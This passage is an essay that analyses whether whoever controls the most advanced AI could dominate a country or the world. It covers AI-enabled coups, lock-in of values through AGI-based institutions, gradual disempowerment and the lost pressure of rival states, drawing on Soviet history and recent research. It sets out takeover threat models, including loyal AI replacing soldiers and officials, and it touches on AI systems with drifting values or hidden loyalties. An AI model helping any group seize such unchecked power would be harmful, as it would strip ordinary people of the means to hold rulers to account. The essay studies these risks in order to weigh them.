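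The threat also has to be believable. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is an act of war, and the leader may doubt that anyone would risk it to prevent a danger that is still uncertain. Cyberattacks are easier to threaten, but the country with the best AI may also have the best defences. The Kimi K3 tests suggest that the leaders have a particularly large advantage in hacking.

### Taking over a government

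The remaining route is a coup in the country with the most advanced AI. A coup normally needs many people to obey orders. In August 1991 the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners' coup collapsed within three days. A small group whose AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials would not need such people to cooperate. The group might be politicians, officers, or executives at the company that built the AI.

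The balance of power between AI companies and the state is unsettled in the United States. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that private American investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the government's budget for non-military AI research in 2025 was about $3.3 billion. The companies also understand their systems better than the officials who regulate them. But the government can still hurt a company badly, as when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in charge in China, so a Chinese lead in AI would strengthen a ruler that already dominates its country.

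A coup by itself brings only national dominance. It could still be a step towards world dominance, because the new rulers could forbid the sales that spread technology abroad, even if this greatly harmed their own people. An elected government would find it much harder to maintain such a ban.

### What each side has to assume

For the leader in AI to dominate the world, AI progress would have to speed up a great deal, and the leader would have to turn it into factories, robots or weapons before others catch up. The leader would also have to keep its methods secret while using the results on a huge scale. Its nuclear-armed rivals would have to fail to stop it, because they either do not notice in time or are afraid to act. Each of these conditions is plausible, but they would all have to hold in the same few months or years.

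Those who doubt that whoever controls the most advanced AI could end up without a peer rival must assume that present conditions will last. Followers can copy today partly because leaders sell access to their best models, and leaders might stop if the models became more useful to them for doing research than for selling. Open-weight developers need chips, and American policy is to keep the best ones out of China. The doubters must also expect rivals to recognise the danger early enough to act, which is hard when the danger comes from software.

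For now, those who doubt that an AI leader could end up without a peer rival have the better case, because followers are only months behind and several companies share the lead. The best evidence against them is the American advantage in chips, which is large and may be growing, and the first signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Dominance within one country is easier to imagine than world dominance, because someone could achieve it without staying ahead of foreign copies or overcoming anyone's nuclear weapons.

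## Which outside pressures would a dominant AI controller escape?

A dominant AI controller with no peer rival would escape the threat of defeat and most comparison with life under other governments. It would also have no foreign government it needed to please, and losing that pressure might harm ordinary people most. Some pressure would remain, because people can judge a ruler without looking abroad. But they also need some way to penalize the ruler for governing badly, and advanced AI could weaken their ability to do so even if a foreign rival remained.

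Nobody is close to this position in late 2026. A controller that reached it might still depend on staff, suppliers and enforcers, but it would have nothing to fear from abroad.

### The three Soviet channels without a rival

| Channel | What the controller escapes | What survives in another form | What never helped the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and technical competition | Defeat, and the cost of matching a rival's weapons | The cost of watching for new rivals | Forced industrialisation, and arms spending at households' expense |
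| Comparison by the elite | Foreign statistics and travel that raise doubts | Comparison between regions and with the past | Alarm about foreign weapons, which brought the arms industry more projects |
| Comparison by citizens | Foreign broadcasts and emigration | Comparison with the past, with promises and with what AI can do | Foreign entertainment that made life under the ruler easier to bear |

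A controller with nobody to fight could spend a much smaller share of output on defence than the Soviet Union did, though it would still have to stop new rivals from appearing. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, expects a dominant institution to watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power or leaving to settle in space. The people under surveillance would lose privacy, but the paper expects the monitoring to take little of the controller's output because loyal AI systems would far outnumber everyone else.

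A controller without a military rival would also have less reason to adopt new technology. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tracked twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries and two centuries. Countries adopted them faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They argue that new technology always hurts some owners of the old kind, and governments are more willing to overrule those owners when they fear other countries.

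One of Milner and Solstad's examples is Stalin's 1931 warning that the Soviet Union had ten years to catch up. Soviet peasants did get tractors, but they got them along with collective farms, so fast adoption of technology is poor evidence of good treatment. Their finding also applies only partly to a dominant AI controller, because they studied countries adopting technology from abroad. A controller that already had the best technology would have nobody to copy.

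Comparing their country with the West helped turn Soviet officials such as Gorbachev and Yakovlev into reformers. Officials in a world without rivals could still compare one region with another, but the controller would decide which results they saw. If AI systems replaced the officials, doubts about the regime might never arise. Finnveden and his co-authors describe how an institution could guard against changes in its AI systems' values by starting a fresh copy with the original values for each difficult decision and letting that copy decide. Such an institution would have no officials whose views changed over a long career, as Gorbachev's did during his thirty years rising through the party.

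Under a dominant AI controller, citizens would lose foreign radio and the chance to emigrate. Losing the radio might matter less than it seems, because comparison with the West put only weak pressure on Soviet leaders to treat people better.

The loss of foreign governments with bargaining power would matter more. Moscow made its few concessions on emigration and dissent when it wanted something from Western governments. Weaker countries might survive alongside a dominant AI controller and complain about how it treated its people, but they would have little to offer that it could not make or take for itself.

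### What is feasible and what is likely

*AGI and Lock-in* gives four reasons why governments have not lasted: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. Foreign intervention includes invasion, which ended the Aztec Empire after about a century. It also includes comparison with other countries, for which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Caplan's argument about Soviet party members losing faith. They argue that neither would matter in a highly unified world, such as one under a world government.

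They think AI could deal with the other three as well. A faction with almost no power would be unlikely to overtake a dominant one by inventing something, and loyal machines would not join a coup. AI systems also do not age, though ageing may not have mattered much anyway. An analysis they cite by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

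Their main conclusion concerns lock-in, a state of affairs in which the holders of power, or their values, become very unlikely to change for a very long time. They make three claims about what would be feasible once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists:

- People could preserve detailed descriptions of their values far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, they could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for stopping.
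- If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

They do not claim that any of this is likely. They accept that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders could never change, and they think getting different groups to agree is a much larger obstacle than cost. They are less sure of the second claim than of the other two, because they cannot rule out every way an AI's values might drift. It also assumes that people learn to build AI that reliably shares their goals, which nobody yet knows how to do.

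They do give reasons to take the possibility seriously. Some past rulers clearly wanted their order to last. And if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability of entering such a state is about 63 percent over a thousand years and more than 99 percent over five thousand. But nobody knows whether the yearly chance is close to that or would stay fixed.

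The argument about foreign intervention is sound but nearly true by definition, since a world without foreign powers has no foreign invasions. It also applies to good governments, and Finnveden and his co-authors note that some stability may be necessary to preserve democracy or basic human rights. The argument about outside comparison is weaker, because people can compare a ruler with things other than foreign countries.

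### Comparison without foreigners

A dominant AI controller would probably look good compared with the past. The Soviet party would have had an easier time if people had judged it only by how much their lives had improved since 1950, and a controller with advanced AI could raise living standards much more. Suppose an economy produces 100 and ordinary people receive 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 and they receive 120, they are twice as well off, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 12 percent.

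*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative disempowerment" for this kind of outcome, in which people keep a good deal of wealth but lose influence over what the economy does. Rapid growth may hide the change from them.

A regime's own promises are a harsher standard. People needed American figures to check the 1961 Party Programme's pledge to overtake American output, but a family still sharing a flat in 1980 knew that the promised end to the housing shortage had not come. The party responded by taking the Programme out of public circulation, which it could have done just as easily if the United States had not existed.

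People could also compare what they had with what the controller's AI could provide. Soviet shoppers had no good way to tell how much meat a better-run economy would have produced, except by looking at other countries. But if an AI can give expert medical advice at almost no cost, a patient who is refused it knows the refusal was a choice. To make this comparison, people would need to know roughly what the AI can do, and the controller could keep its best systems to itself. It would have good reasons to withhold some knowledge, such as how to make weapons, and outsiders would struggle to tell those reasons from excuses.

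None of these comparisons would harm the controller by itself. Discontent hurt the Soviet leadership mainly because the economy needed people's work. A controller whose AI did the work could ignore discontent, though it might still worry about revolt.

A dominant AI controller would still face the internal problem of identifying threats to its rule. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that any system for predicting who is dangerous has to trade false alarms against missed threats. In the paper's example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. People also learn to avoid the behaviour that gets them flagged, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. The paper concludes that better AI can shift this problem but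 never remove it.

Their arithmetic is right for a single test, but repeated tests would help. If a second, equally accurate test rechecked everyone the first had flagged, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 100 innocent people would still be flagged. A third such test would leave about one. Real tests would help less, because they often rely on the same data and repeat each other's errors.

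The controller also probably would not mind the false alarms. They endanger a ruler when the people they anger can act against him. In late 2022 the Chinese government abandoned its strict covid controls after protests in many cities, although economic strain also mattered. A ruler with automated security forces might tolerate the anger.

### Would a ruler without enemies be kinder?

Rivalry with the West often made life worse for people under Soviet rule, so people might be better off under a controller that has no rivals. Such a controller would lose its main reason for arms spending and one of its best excuses for secrecy.

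A ruler with no rival would probably keep fewer secrets. It would not need to hide its military budget for the sake of disarmament talks, as the Soviet government apparently did. But it could still want to keep secrets from its own citizens, as the party did when it withdrew its Programme.

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that competition can cause harm. Companies and governments hand work and decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. A country that insisted on human soldiers, or on human approval for every important decision, would lose speed and income. They warn that the world's most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least influence.

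A dominant controller could resist this by keeping people in charge of courts and ministries, however slow they were, because nobody would overtake it. Finnveden and his co-authors similarly argue that a dominant institution could check the safety of its AI systems by very slow and expensive methods, since it could stop anyone else from using less careful ones.

But having no rival would not give the controller a reason to do any of this. Governments also adopt AI because it makes administration cheaper and gives them more control, and both reasons would remain. AI officials, if they stayed loyal, would not build their own followings or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, which would appeal to any ruler afraid of a coup.

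Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competition once set a rough limit on how much damage ruinous beliefs could do, because communities that adopted them tended to lose out to their neighbours. A ruler of the whole world would have no neighbours, so this limit would not apply.

Their scenario depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stalled while people were still doing much of the work, any ruler would continue to need them, with or without a rival.

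In their essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine consider whether a single dominant actor could free people from competitive pressure. They think the risk is far too great, because nobody could correct the outcome if the actor were corrupt or a later transfer of power went wrong. They also consider seeking power for generous reasons and then using it selfishly one of the most typical human failures. This is a strong objection to seeking dominance on purpose, but it does not show that one ruler would treat people worse than several governments locked in an arms race would. An end to fighting also has considerable value, as the two centuries of peace in Tokugawa Japan illustrate.

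### When people no longer make states strong

AI could undermine the assumption, made so far, that a peer rival gives a ruler some reason to look after people. Rivalry pushed states to invest in their people because healthy, educated people made better workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to citizens because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service. If AI does the work and the fighting, a ruler could face a dangerous rival and still gain nothing by building schools.

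Suppose a government has 10 units of money to spend. Spending them on schools would add 15 units to the country's strength, and spending them on machines would add 12. A government afraid of its rival would build schools. If AI changes those gains to 2 for schools and 30 for machines, the same government would buy machines out of the same fear, and the more dangerous the rival, the harder it would be to justify spending anything on schools. A ruler with no rival would then be freer to build schools, if he wanted to.

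States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about 200 of them, so it may well depend on conditions that could disappear. *Tearing at the Seams?* reviews explanations for why modern democracies emerged and survived, and finds that large-scale automation of labour and the possibility of rising inequality threaten them most.

Something similar may have happened with much older technologies. Drago and Laine retell an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariot-riding elite, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. States competed in both periods, but they needed different things to win. *Anarchy as Architect* concludes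 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Oil states provide more recent evidence, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money without much help from their citizens. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

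Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gave some rulers a reason to win support by providing public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI. Such a government could spot most threats early, and armed drones might make an uprising hopeless. Even a ruler who had made concessions could return to repression once the danger passed.

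They have more faith in institutions that are already strong when the money arrives. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth. One study they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. AI differs from oil in that oil runs out and oil states still need people to run them. Both differences suggest that AI would weaken a government's dependence on its people more than oil does.

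A generous state might not fall very far behind its rivals, though. Drago and Laine worry that a state that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income would fall behind other states, but how far behind depends on how much of its output the income takes. Suppose two equal economies reinvest all they can and grow by 30 percent a year. If one gives its people a tenth of what it would have reinvested, its growth falls to 27 percent, and after twenty years it is about 37 percent smaller than the other. If AI has made it so rich that a comfortable life for everyone takes only a hundredth, its growth falls to 29.7 percent, and it ends up less than 5 percent smaller. A government that wanted to be generous could probably survive the smaller gap.

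People might also find it harder to leave. The rulers who took in French Protestants after 1685 wanted their skills. A government whose AI did all the skilled work might still accept refugees out of kindness, or to embarrass its rival, but it would not need them. A peer rival with such AI could therefore keep pressing the controller to perform while protecting people much less than the West once protected Soviet emigrants.

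### Who could show that a promise had been broken?

Anyone trying to win the AI race can make the obvious promise that everyone will share the benefits later. The Soviet party made a similar promise in 1961, and OpenAI has made one too. Drago and Laine recount that OpenAI set up a corporate structure that would distribute profits above a certain level to the world if AGI came to make up most of the economy, and later moved to remove the limits on what it could keep. Outsiders could object because the original terms were public and OpenAI did not control the press or the courts.

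A broken promise would be much harder to prove if its terms were vague than if it set deadlines, as the Soviet targets of 1961 did. If the controller promises to share the benefits once it is safe to do so, and also decides what counts as safe, the promise can never be overdue.

Even precise terms are of little use if only the controller knows the facts. Suppose a controller promises people half of everything its AI produces. It reports output of 1,000 and hands over 500. If the true figure is 5,000, people are getting only a tenth, but they cannot tell from their own lives because they receive 500 either way.

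The published Soviet defence budget was a deception of this kind. The CIA, which had its own satellites and analysts and good reason to doubt Moscow, challenged it most persistently. Without a rival, nobody would have both the means and the motive to do such work. Kulveit and colleagues note that people already lack external reference points for judging how well many large social systems serve them, and a unified world would have even fewer.

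Rivals give biased accounts of each other. American hawks exaggerated Soviet military spending, and Soviet newspapers dwelt on American unemployment. But two biased sources can be better than one if their biases are opposed. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) compares a single source with two opposed ones in a formal model, and finds that under the right conditions competition brings total welfare close to what it would be if the audience knew everything. The model also allows for cases in which a monopoly raises total welfare but leaves the audience worse off, because the total includes the sources' own gains. People whose only source is the controller could be in that position.

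Insiders might leak the true figures, but people would need a way to check the leak. Harrison could not decide whether the Konoplev report on Soviet military spending was genuine. Convincing AI forgeries would make verification harder, and the controller could dismiss a real document as a fake.

AI might also help people hold a controller to its promises. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speculate that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between them and give those systems the power to enforce it. A promise to share would then not depend on the controller staying honest. But the groups would have to agree to this before any of them became dominant, because the winner would have no reason to create something that could overrule it. Each group would also need to be sure that the systems had no hidden loyalty to another group, which nobody can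 yet verify.

Courts and elected parliaments could partly replace the pressure of outside competition, as they did for Western welfare states after 1991. These institutions would help only while the controller could not overrule them, so they would have to limit its power before it became dominant.

People who doubt they could later check whether a promise was kept can ask for something now, such as shares in AI companies or control of some of the computing power. A dominant controller could still take these back, but everyone who lost them would know.
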